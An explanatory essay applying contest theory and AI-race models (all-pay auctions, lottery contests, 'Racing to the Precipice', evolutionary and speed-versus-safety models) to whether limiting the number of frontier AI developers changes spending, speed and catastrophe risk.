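# Limiting the number of competitors in a costly AI race: effects on investment, speed and safety

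## How a contest works when every competitor pays

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Each tries to build a stronger model before the others do, and must commit very large sums to chips, electricity and research staff before it knows who will lead. One proposal for making this race less dangerous is to limit the number of companies in it. A government might license only a few developers or merge the leading projects into one. Supporters expect a firm with fewer rivals to be more careful. Critics reply that reducing the number of competitors can make the remaining firms spend more and move faster, or that having several competitors has other benefits.

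Heads of AI companies have said publicly that they would rather slow down if their rivals did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement to slow down is very hard to get. If it is, the number of rivals might matter a great deal, and economists have developed theory on how that number affects a contest.

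A contest is a competition in which entrants spend resources to win a prize and losers do not get their spending back. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists litigation, promotion tournaments, military conflict and R&D as examples. Corchón's *The theory of contests* breaks a contest into five parts: the contenders, the effort each can make, the cost of that effort, the prize, and a rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. Effort means whatever a competitor spends to win. Auction theorists call it a bid, and economists who study research races call it an investment.

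Such spending is a sunk cost, meaning that the firm cannot recover it whatever the outcome, so it should not affect the firm's later decisions. People do not always reason that way. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) ran a two-stage contest in the laboratory and found that players who had spent more in the first stage bid more in the second. The basic models avoid the problem by having each firm decide only once.

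Most of the theory uses one of two rules for picking the winner. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins and every bidder pays its own bid. In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, spending more raises the chance of winning but does not guarantee it.

### How far an AI race is an all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction every bidder pays its bid, whereas in an ordinary auction only the winner pays. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, describe taking part in an all-pay auction as an "unconditional commitment". Training a frontier model resembles such an auction because the company pays for the computing time even if a rival releases something better the following week, and it has to build and power the data centre before training can start. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in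 *The all-pay auction with complete information*, count R&D races among the standard uses of the model because the greatest effort wins the prize and everyone else's effort goes unrewarded.

The second-best AI company still has paying customers, so "unrewarded" is too strong a word for it. Recent models of AI races allow for this. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm earns a continuing profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, so the firm behind earns less but still earns something. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the company that ends behind keeps everything it earned along the way and misses only the final prize. Earnings like these shrink the stakes. If the leader of a two-firm race earns 100 and the follower earns 40 regardless of what it spent, the two are competing for the difference of 60, which is the value to use in the formulas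 below.

Hardware is the other weak point in the comparison, because a company that falls behind can still use its chips and buildings for its next model or rent them out. *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits* (2020) starts from the observation that forfeiting the entire bid is the most commonly studied case but not the only one. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) includes a "war of investment", in which two rivals build up capital to stay in the contest, and the one that invests more collects monopoly profits and the benefit of any capital it has left. The all-pay auction is therefore an extreme case, useful because it has an exact solution and lets researchers see the effect of each departure from it.

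### When the highest bid wins

Suppose n firms all value the prize at V and can each spend any amount from zero upwards. Information is complete, so every competitor knows every other's strength or valuation of the prize. With private information, each would know its own but only the distribution of the others'. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, solved for the equilibrium among lobbyists seeking a government favour, and the same mathematics applies here.

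No set of fixed bids is stable, because some firm could always do better by changing its bid. A firm that bids something, but less than the top bid, loses and pays anyway, so it would do better to bid zero. In a stable set, then, all the positive bids would have to be equal. But if several firms tie, any of them could add a dollar and take the whole prize (or, if the tied bid is already as high as V, save money by dropping out). If only one firm bids, it could bid less and still win. If nobody bids, any firm could win the prize by bidding a dollar.

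An equilibrium therefore has to involve unpredictable bids. Each firm draws its bid at random from some distribution, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Write F(b) for the probability that a firm bids at most b. A firm that bids b wins if all n − 1 rivals bid less, and this happens with probability F(b)^(n−1). Its expected profit is therefore

V · F(b)^(n−1) − b.

A firm will mix only among bids that do equally well, since otherwise it would always choose the best one. So this expression must have the same value at every bid the firm might make. Those bids reach down to zero, where a firm pays almost nothing and almost never wins, so the common value is zero. Setting the expression to zero and solving gives

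F(b) = (b/V)^(1/(n−1)), for b between 0 and V.

With two firms, the chance that a given firm bids b or less is b/V, where V is the value of the prize, so every bid from zero to V is equally likely. As the number of firms grows, low bids become more likely. For a prize of 100, the chance that a given firm bids 10 or less is 10 per cent with two firms, 32 per cent with three and 56 per cent with five. A firm with four rivals usually bids low but occasionally bids very high.

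The average bid is V minus the area under F, or V − V(n−1)/n = V/n. The n firms together therefore spend V on average, however many there are, and each expects zero profit. The share of the prize's value that competitors together spend trying to win it is called rent dissipation, and here it averages 100%.

The expected highest bid also matters for a race, and it follows from the same distribution. The probability that all n bids are at most b is F(b)^n, which equals (b/V)^(n/(n−1)), so the expected highest bid is V · n/(2n−1). It falls towards half the prize as more firms join.

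These are averages, and in a particular race the firms together can spend more than the prize is worth. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* puts the probability of this at 0.50 with two players, falling to 0.44 as the number of players grows without limit. An industry can therefore spend more than it could ever earn back even if none of its members has miscalculated.

The random bids in the model can represent budgets that companies choose deliberately but rivals cannot predict. Amann and Leininger show that if each firm has a little private information and chooses one definite bid based on it, the distribution of bids approaches the random one as the uncertainty shrinks. Complete dissipation also occurs in some contests without random bids. In *Search Contests* (2026), N employers pay a cost c for each candidate they examine and then compete for a prize W through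 the quality of the hire. Each stops at the first candidate above a fixed threshold that a share Nc/W of candidates would pass. An employer therefore examines W/(Nc) candidates on average, at an average cost of W/N, so total spending again averages W.

With three or more equal firms, the equilibrium above is the only symmetric one, but Baye and colleagues found a continuum of others in which some firms stay out part or all of the time. Total spending averages V in all of them, but the expected highest bid varies. For example, one of three equal firms may always bid zero while the other two behave as if they were alone, and the expected highest bid is then that of a two-firm race. The result about total spending is therefore much more robust than the result about the leader.

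### When spending buys a chance

Breakthroughs in research involve luck, and the firm with the largest budget does not always get there first. The lottery contest puts the luck into the rule. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend X, it wins with probability x/(x + X), just as a person who holds a quarter of the raffle tickets wins a quarter of the time. Its expected profit is

V · x/(x + X) − x.

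Spending one more dollar is worth it as long as the dollar adds more than a dollar's worth of winning chances. The firm stops where the two are equal, which is where V · X/(x + X)² = 1. If all n firms are alike they spend the same amount, so X = (n − 1)x, and substituting gives

x = V(n − 1)/n².

Each firm now has a stable fixed bid and does not need to randomise. With two firms and a prize of 100, each spends 25, wins half the time and expects a profit of 25. If one firm raised its spending to 36 while its rival stayed at 25, it would win 59 per cent of the time but expect a profit of only 23. Cutting its spending to 16 would also reduce its expected profit to 23.

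Total spending is V(n − 1)/n. As the number of firms grows, total spending rises toward the value of the whole prize, while spending per firm falls. Corchón proves that this pattern holds for a broad class of such contests. He also works out a version in which the chances of winning depend on spending raised to some power, which determines how much a spending advantage counts. Reducing the power from one to one half halves every firm's spending. As the power increases without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, as Baye and colleagues point out. The choice of model therefore depends on how decisive a small lead in resources is, and people who know the AI industry well may disagree about that.

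### A prize of 100

| Prize of 100 | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction: expected total spending | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All-pay auction: expected spending per firm | 50 | 33.3 | 20 |
| All-pay auction: expected highest bid | 66.7 | 60 | 55.6 |
| Lottery contest: total spending | 50 | 66.7 | 80 |
| Lottery contest: spending per firm | 25 | 22.2 | 16 |

Whether fewer competitors would "calm the race" depends on the contest rule and on which measure in this table is used. Going from five firms to two leaves total spending unchanged in the all-pay auction and cuts it by more than a third in the lottery contest. Spending per firm rises under both rules. If speed depends on the leader's own spending, the leader of the all-pay race gets faster, since the top bid rises from 55.6 to 66.7.

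In the lottery contest, speed depends on what the luck represents. If each firm's discovery arrives at a random time, at a rate proportional to the firm's spending, its chance of being first equals its share of total spending, which is the lottery rule. The average wait for the first discovery is inversely proportional to total spending, so a fall in the total from 80 to 50 makes the wait 60 per cent longer. In this case, having fewer firms delays the discovery, even though each remaining firm spends more than before.

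The table starts at two firms because a lone bidder in either contest can win by bidding almost nothing. Going from two firms to one therefore differs from every other reduction, and results about going from five firms to three provide little support for the argument for a single project.

The flat line at 100 is partly an artefact of simple assumptions. Hillman and Samet consider a minimum outlay for taking part, which a frontier training run surely has. With a minimum of 20, expected total spending is 96 for two firms, 91 for three and 87 for five, because the chance that every firm stays out rises with the number of firms. They also show that risk-averse firms spend less than the prize in total. Reusable hardware raises gross spending. If every firm can recover a third of its outlay, win or lose, firms bid until the unrecoverable two-thirds adds up to the prize, which makes the gross total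 150.

Diminishing returns also affect the outcome. Vartiainen (2007), in *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions*, solves the case in which doubling the bid quadruples its cost. If the bid is technical progress and the cost is money, the firms' total spending still equals the prize on average, but their combined progress rises with the number of firms. With two firms, it is 1.33 times what the whole prize would buy a single firm, and it rises toward 2 times as more join. The leader's progress still falls as firms join, from 0.80 on the same scale with two firms to 0.71 with five, so that result in the table still holds.

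### Where safety comes in

These formulas don't include safety, so any conclusion about it requires an added assumption about where the danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of a disaster that ends everyone's profits rises with the technology level of the most advanced firm, regardless of whether a rival is close behind. If danger in the all-pay auction similarly begins once any firm spends more than 80, the probability of crossing that line is 36 per cent with two firms, 28 per cent with three and 24 per cent with five, so having more competitors is safer. If instead every dollar spent by any firm carries the same small risk of an accident, the number of firms makes no difference to safety in the all-pay auction, while having fewer firms is safer in the lottery contest.

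Fudenberg and Koh compare one firm with two. When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, two firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. How much further depends on whether one firm's progress raises the percentage gain in profit that the other would get from more progress of its own. If it does not, the second firm adds nothing to the risk.

A firm can also gain speed by taking more risk, which its total budget would not reveal. In the two-company game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, each company chooses in every round between Safe, which costs it something and moves it forward by 1, and Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5 but raises its chance of losing all its earnings if it wins. Over nine rounds, the expected length of the race, a company that always chooses Unsafe moves 13.5 units, while one that always chooses Safe moves 9.

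Limiting the number of competitors can move total spending, spending per firm, the leader's speed, and safety in different directions at once. Anyone making a claim about such limits therefore has to specify which outcome they mean. Evidence about one outcome is weak evidence about the others unless someone shows how they are linked.

### Who wants more effort

Advice from this literature can also mislead because much of it is written from the viewpoint of an organiser who sets up the contest and benefits from the effort, like an employer who offers a promotion. Vartiainen takes the seller's side, but he notes that the sum of the bids can be read as revenue or as an aggregate loss of resources, and that a higher sum is not necessarily good news on the second reading. Corchón makes a similar distinction based on what the contest produces. He writes that a planner who cares about social welfare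 would simply stop many fights over monopoly rights, but might subsidise contests that yield something useful, such as R&D.

AI research yields useful things, but it may also endanger people outside the contest. A safety regulator may therefore want less effort where a contest organiser wants more, and would then need to reverse the advice meant for organisers. An organiser who wants the best single entry in a symmetric all-pay auction should admit two contestants, so a regulator who wants a slower leader should prefer more. In a lottery contest, an organiser who wants the most total effort should admit everyone, so a regulator who wants less should keep the field small. The reversed advice thus points in opposite directions under the two rules, which is one reason it matters so much which rule is closer to the real race.

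The reversal applies only to effort that makes AI more capable. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that a regulator run its own all-pay auction, in which companies submit models and effectively bid with their compliance, so the regulator wants bids to be as high as possible. Every model that clears a minimum standard earns a reward, and the companies that clear it then compete in pairs for a premium.

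## The case for fewer competitors: teams that give up safety to win

The classic argument that fewer competitors make a race safer comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, teams compete only by skipping precautions, not by spending money. A lot of later work on AI races starts from this model.

In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which covers talent, money, equipment and everything else that makes a team fast, apart from recklessness. Each team's c is random, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

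A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is the enmity between teams. With e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The examples below use e = 0.5, so a team values a rival's success halfway between its own success and a disaster.

The other important number is µ, the largest lead in capability that one team can have over another, measured in units of safety. With µ = 1, the weakest possible team can catch up with a fully cautious strongest team by dropping every precaution. With µ = 6, doing so closes only a sixth of the gap. When µ is high, therefore, a team gains little speed by dropping precautions.

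This is a contest in which teams bid by giving up safety. Unlike an all-pay auction, it has no sunk costs, because only the winner's safety matters and a careless team that loses is no worse off for having been careless.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model three times, under different assumptions about what the teams know.

In the first version nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. It now beats some rivals that would have beaten it narrowly, and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with letting an equally safe rival win, is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es. The gain is therefore εes/µ. Against this, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is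 now more likely to fail by ε. The cost is ε/n. Gain and cost are equal when

s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), falling to zero once µ reaches en.

More competitors give each team more reason to cut safety. A team in a large field will probably lose, so it will probably never face the consequences of its own carelessness, while the gain from a small cut in safety does not depend directly on n. Enmity has the same effect as the number of teams, since e and n appear only as a product. Five teams with enmity 0.2 run the same risk as two teams with enmity 0.5, so getting rivals to mind each other's success less would be an alternative to removing some of them.

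In the second version each team knows its own capability but not the others', which is private information in the sense used earlier. Stronger teams can afford more care, so suppose that safety rises in proportion to capability, with s = kx for a team of capability x. Scores then rise with capability at the rate 1 − k, and a team that cuts its safety by ε moves past any rival that is up to ε/(1 − k) stronger. The chance that the best of its n − 1 rivals lies in that narrow band is the band's width times (n − 1)x^(n−2)/µ^(n−1). Overtaking that rival is again worth es. The cost is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway, which is (x/µ)^(n−1). When gain equals cost, most of the terms cancel and leave ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, so that

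s(x) = x/T, where T = 1 + e(n − 1).

A team with capability T or more is completely safe. Averaging 1 − s(x) over the capabilities the winner might have gives the probability of disaster:

1 − µn/((n + 1)T) if µ is below T,

T^n/((n + 1)µ^n) if µ is T or more.

In the third version every team knows every capability. The strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and if it does so it expects a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays only if Δ is less than es, so the leader can raise its safety as far as

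s = Δ/e

without provoking a challenge, and can be completely safe if its lead is e or more. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 supports a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 removes the danger altogether. Averaged over all possible leads, the probability of disaster is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e,

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) if µ is e or more.

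The number of teams matters in this version because the average gap between the two strongest teams, µ/(n + 1), shrinks as more teams compete.

### Two teams and five

| Probability of disaster, e = 0.5 | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capability known | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability known | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
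| All capabilities known | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

When skimping on safety makes teams much faster (µ = 1), a race between two teams is safer than a race between five, whatever the teams know. But if teams know at least their own strength, a two-team race still ends in disaster about half the time, so on these assumptions a safety policy would have to do more than limit the number of teams.

The exception is the middle row at µ = 6, where five teams are safer than two. With five teams, a risk-taker is less likely to win, although the extra rivals don't make anyone more careful. A team with capability 1 chooses safety of 0.67 against one rival and 0.33 against four. With two teams, only those with capability below 1.5 take any risk, and one of them wins only if both teams are below 1.5, which happens 6.3 per cent of the time. With five teams, the threshold rises to 3, so more teams take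 risks, but a risk-taker wins only if all five are below 3, which happens 3.1 per cent of the time. A winning risk-taker causes a disaster a third of the time in the two-team race and a sixth of the time in the five-team race. Multiplying these probabilities gives the table's overall chance of disaster, which is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

When all teams' capabilities are known, the same change in the number of teams has the opposite effect. The leader takes fewer safety precautions when a rival is close behind, however capable the leader is. At µ = 6, the chance that the lead is less than 0.5 is 16 per cent with two teams and 35 per cent with five.

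At e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, where the chance of disaster is only 5 per cent with either number. At e = 1, this happens at about 7.3, where the chance is 2.5 per cent. The exception therefore applies to races that are already fairly safe by the model's standards, although a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe is hardly negligible. The safest number of teams can also fall in the middle of the range. At µ = 3.5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with three teams, compared with 6.1 per cent with two and 7.7 per cent with five.

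Armstrong and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of teams helps in most situations, and that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to do it. Dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the divided teams could not remember each other's capabilities. The researchers also suggest building trust between teams, which lowers e, and steering research toward approaches where taking risks brings little return, which raises µ.

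"Racing to the Precipice" also concludes that letting teams know their own capability, or everyone's, never makes the race safer than if they knew neither. Either kind of knowledge can be the more dangerous, as the two-team columns of the table show. In 2013 the paper described AI research as close to the no-information case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That is harder to believe of companies that have released several generations of models and can test each other's products. If they are now closer to the bottom row of the table, the case for a small field is stronger.

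### Which teams leave

The comparison between five teams and two describes what happens if chance decides which teams leave. Actual limits on entry would rarely remove teams at random.

If three teams have publicly known capabilities of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.0, and e = 0.5, the leader is ahead by 0.4, so its safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. Barring the weakest team changes nothing, because the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. In this model, a licensing scheme that kept out small firms but left the top two in place would therefore have no effect on safety. If the top two merge, the lead is at least 1.0 and the chance of disaster falls to zero. But if the second and third teams merge to catch up, and reach 2.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Encouraging mergers in general could therefore make disaster more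 likely, since followers presumably have at least as much reason to merge as leaders do.

Excluded teams might not object to a limit on competitors, because in the model they can do better outside a small race than in a large one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which uses the model to study a pledge by developers to give away extreme profits, gives each team's expected payoff before anyone knows the teams' capabilities. A team gets 1 if it wins, which has probability 1/n, and 1 − e if another team wins, but it gets nothing if there is a disaster. With µ = 1, e = 0.5 and capabilities that become public before the race, each team expects 0.20 in a race of five and 0.44 in a race of two. A team left out of the two-team race gets 0.5 if the race ends safely, which has a 58 per cent chance, so it expects 0.29, still more than in the race of five.

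No team would drop out on its own, though, because a team that left the other four to race would expect a payoff of 0.194 instead of 0.197. The teams need an agreement that removes several at once. That agreement also depends on the teams fearing the race. At µ = 6, a team that stands aside for two others expects 0.46, less than the 0.49 it would get by racing against four.

### What the model leaves out

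In the model, capability costs nothing and no team can change it. The model therefore leaves out investment and cannot be used to predict what two firms would spend if three others left. This is its largest gap, because the dispute about the number of competitors is partly about spending.

The model implies that adding teams makes the race faster, but this result is suspect because teams get their capability at random, without paying for it. At µ = 6 with no capability known, every team is completely safe whether there are two or five, yet the winner's average score rises from 3 to 4 because the best of five random draws tends to be higher than the best of two. In the all-pay auction, where firms have to pay for their speed, the highest bid falls as firms join.

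Adding spending to the model could change its result about safety, depending on how the money affects the gap between firms. Under both contest rules in the previous section, spending per firm rises when the field shrinks. If this made the two remaining firms more capable by the same amount, the lead between them and the leader's safety would stay the same, but AI would arrive sooner. The race would become safer if one firm pulled ahead and more dangerous if the extra money helped the follower catch up. Working out which would happen requires a model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues with a narrower point, that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives, and cites later work on what happens when an industry splits into more firms.

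The model also assumes that safety's only drawback is lost speed relative to rivals. A lone team has no rivals, so it chooses complete safety and never causes a disaster. Any argument for a single project relies heavily on this assumption. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, even a monopolist takes some risk for profit.

Then there is the rule that the top score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call this a strong assumption and replace it with a rule that leaves room for luck. In their model two states compete, and state 1 wins with probability

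e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the scores, e is here the base of natural logarithms, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time when m = 1 and 99 per cent of the time when m = 10. As m grows without limit, the rule becomes the one in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, so the 2013 model probably overstates the danger of a race in which luck matters (they also reach a kinder verdict on public information, except in very decisive races).

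Adding competitors still seems to reduce safety after this change. In the solution for the case where no state knows its capability, safety falls as the number of states rises. If the loser's safety also counts, the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's. This is because, as with other public goods, each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit.

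The disaster in the 2013 model hits everyone equally. Bova and colleagues point out that it need not be extinction, and that an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also fit. This assumption makes the race more dangerous, because losing does not protect a team from a disaster caused by a careless winner. If a disaster instead ruined only the team that caused it, and the losers kept 1 − e either way, the second team would overtake only if s − Δ were greater than 1 − e. A leader with a lead of 0.1 could then maintain safety of 0.6 without being overtaken, compared with 0.2 in the original model. Some harms from AI would fall mainly on the company responsible and others would not, so any particular danger may fall between these two cases.

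Finally, each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once. Armstrong and colleagues defend this by imagining that teams cut safety a little at a time in response to each other until nobody wants to cut further. But teams could also increase safety in small steps. A company can see a rival slow down and do the same, or its managers can become frightened by what they are building and add precautions late.

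*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from a full pause to a full sprint, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk there are at least two equilibria, one in which the firms race for ever and another in which they pause together while their technology is only moderately ahead of safety research. The same two firms could therefore race or pause depending on what each expects of the other, a result that a one-move model cannot show. This suggests that reducing the number of competitors to two would not by itself determine whether they race or pause.

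### Firms that copy what works

A second family of models, from evolutionary game theory, drops the assumption that teams work out an equilibrium. Instead, players try strategies and tend to copy whichever earns more, and the researcher looks for the strategies that take over the population. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to an AI race and varied the number of competitors.

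In the modelled race, a safe firm needs W rounds to finish and pays a cost c in each round. An unsafe firm skips the cost and moves v times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything. Firms share a market worth b in every round, and whoever finishes first takes a prize B. A firm may be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, meaning it starts safe and stays safe only while every other firm in its group was safe in the previous round.

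In a short race, where the prize B is worth far more than the earnings along the way, each of N firms expects B/N if all are safe. If all are unsafe, each wins just as often and collects v times as much per round because the race ends sooner, but it keeps the winnings only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of a setback. The firms as a group therefore do better with safety if p is greater than 1 − 1/v. This threshold is the same for any number of firms, and with v = 1.5 it is a one-in-three risk.

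Whether safety actually spreads is another matter. A safe firm gets a share of the prize only if every rival is also safe, since one unsafe firm is enough to beat it. An unsafe firm has to share only with other unsafe firms. Adding up both payoffs over every possible mix of the two types, Han and colleagues find that safety takes over only if

p > 1 − 1/(vN·H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With v = 1.5, the required risk is 0.78 for two firms, 0.88 for three and 0.94 for five. Between 0.33 and these figures, all the firms would be better off safe, but they mostly end up unsafe. That range widens as firms join because a larger group is more likely to include a firm that ignores precautions. This result supports Armstrong and colleagues, although the two models make quite different assumptions. Here, the setback falls only on the unsafe firm, and the thresholds in a short race stay the same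 when Han and colleagues make the other firms share the loss.

In a long race, by contrast, the finish can be so distant that firms care mainly about each round's earnings. If nobody is checking for unsafe work either, conditionally safe firms hold their own against unsafe ones when the risk p is greater than c/b. This condition, which governs how firms behave, also doesn't depend on the number of firms. With c = 1 and b = 6, a risk of 0.17 is enough for two firms or for five.

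In a long race, the firms' common interest depends on how many of them compete. Each safe firm pays all of c but gets a smaller share of b as others join, so firms do better if all are safe than if all are reckless only when p exceeds Nc/b, which is 0.33 for two firms and 0.83 for five. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking sometimes deserves encouragement in such a race. But they measure welfare by the firms' average payoff, and a regulator worried about harm to everyone else would have no reason to accept that measure.

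Supporters of fewer competitors who rely on this model therefore have to believe that the race is short. Many people at the leading companies seem to believe that. But the claim is about how firms weigh the final prize against this year's revenue, and that revenue has become large.

Later work in this family has mostly not varied the number of competitors. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, kept each race between two firms and varied who races against whom. When every firm had the same number of rivals, as on a grid, the results barely differed from the original ones. When a few firms had many rivals and most had few, unsafe development became much less common. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, also kept to two players but added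 a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies its rival. This strategy does best at intermediate risk, so a race can turn unsafe from the first move even with only one competitor.

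## The case for fewer competitors: firms that divide resources between speed and safety

Safety teams and teams that build stronger models both need skilled researchers and computing time. An AI company therefore has to decide how to divide these resources between them, and the number of its rivals may affect its choice. Armstrong and colleagues left this decision out of their 2013 model.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI and lowers the firm's chance of developing it first.

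### A fixed pool of resources

Suppose the industry's total resources are fixed. In this model, fragmentation, which means dividing the industry among more competitors, leads each firm to put a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives. Because total spending is fixed, the result concerns only speed and safety, whereas the aim in the contests described earlier was to explain how much firms spend.

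Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. When there are more firms than that, they still race, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

A firm may keep racing even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value to it. Suppose a firm values a safe AGI of its own at 50 and a catastrophe at −100, and gets nothing if a rival builds a safe AGI. Achieving AGI is worth 20 to the firm if the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, but −10 if the chance is 40 per cent. Risk rises as firms join, so the value eventually falls below zero. But a firm that drops out while a rival continues still faces the 40 per cent risk, which is worth −40 to it, so it would rather be the one that wins. Dziuda, in an account published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026),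 explains that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar "suicide region" from a model of when firms choose to invest.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, but raises that risk if the number is above it.

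One plausible reason for the reversal is how firms feel about delay. A firm below the critical number wants AGI to arrive, so it spends on speed both to beat its rivals and to enjoy the benefits earlier. If every firm is well funded, AGI is coming soon anyway, so the second motive weakens and the firm can put more into safety. A firm above the critical number would prefer AGI to come later, which gives it some reason to hold back. But when its rivals are well funded, holding back delays AGI by very little, so that reason weakens and more of the extra money goes into speed.

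This complicates proposals to restrict computing power. In an industry with few firms, a restriction could leave them with too little for safety, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In a crowded industry, the same support would increase the danger. Applying the result therefore requires knowing whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad the firms think it would be. People in the field disagree a great deal about both.

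The effect of adding a competitor can depend on who it is. According to the Harris School's account of the model, adding a government-sponsored project that prioritized safety could improve the outcome by encouraging private firms to be more cautious.

### When a firm accepts another month of delay

The economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University quantifies the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a preprint dated November 2026. The race lasts for a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout this period. Gan sets the share for safety research at 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers.

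Since the safety share is fixed, a firm in this model gets more safety by taking more time. Safety researchers learn more every month, and what they learn makes all later models less dangerous. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at any later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. Going slowly also means the firm spends longer running models that are already dangerous, but in the main calibration this increases the risk by less than the extra research reduces it.

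Gan adds up the danger over the takeoff period into a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a probability of 75 per cent. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay would lower H, so a V of 8 per cent a month means a reduction of 0.08. In the main calibration, V is higher when firms are going faster.

If no firm causes a catastrophe, each keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any firm destroys every firm's business and the prize. Finishing early improves a firm's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. Each month of lead multiplies the firm's odds against a rival by e^κ, and Gan uses κ = 0.075. A firm that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three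 finish together.

Suppose that three evenly matched firms are racing, and one considers finishing a month later. Discounting reduces the value of its payoff by r = 0.25 per cent. Its chance of winning also falls, by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. Gan sets the prize at 3B, where B is the value of each firm's own business, so the firm expects a total of 2B (its own business plus a third of the prize). The lower chance of winning reduces that total by 0.05B, or another 2.5 per cent. For N firms, this second loss is κ(N−1)π/N of the expected total, where π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, here one half.

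In return the firm gets a safer world. But it slows only its own research, which accounts for one Nth of the industry's danger, so the cumulative hazard falls by V/N. The firm accepts the delay if V/N is greater than r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition

V > Nr + κ(N−1)π.

For three firms the right-hand side, which Gan calls the racing hurdle, is 8.3 per cent a month.

A common rule sets one limit on the pace of capability research for every competitor, so all the firms slow down together and none falls behind. H falls by the whole of V, so the firms as a group gain from another month whenever V is greater than r. This threshold is 0.25 per cent, about one thirty-third of the threshold for a racing firm.

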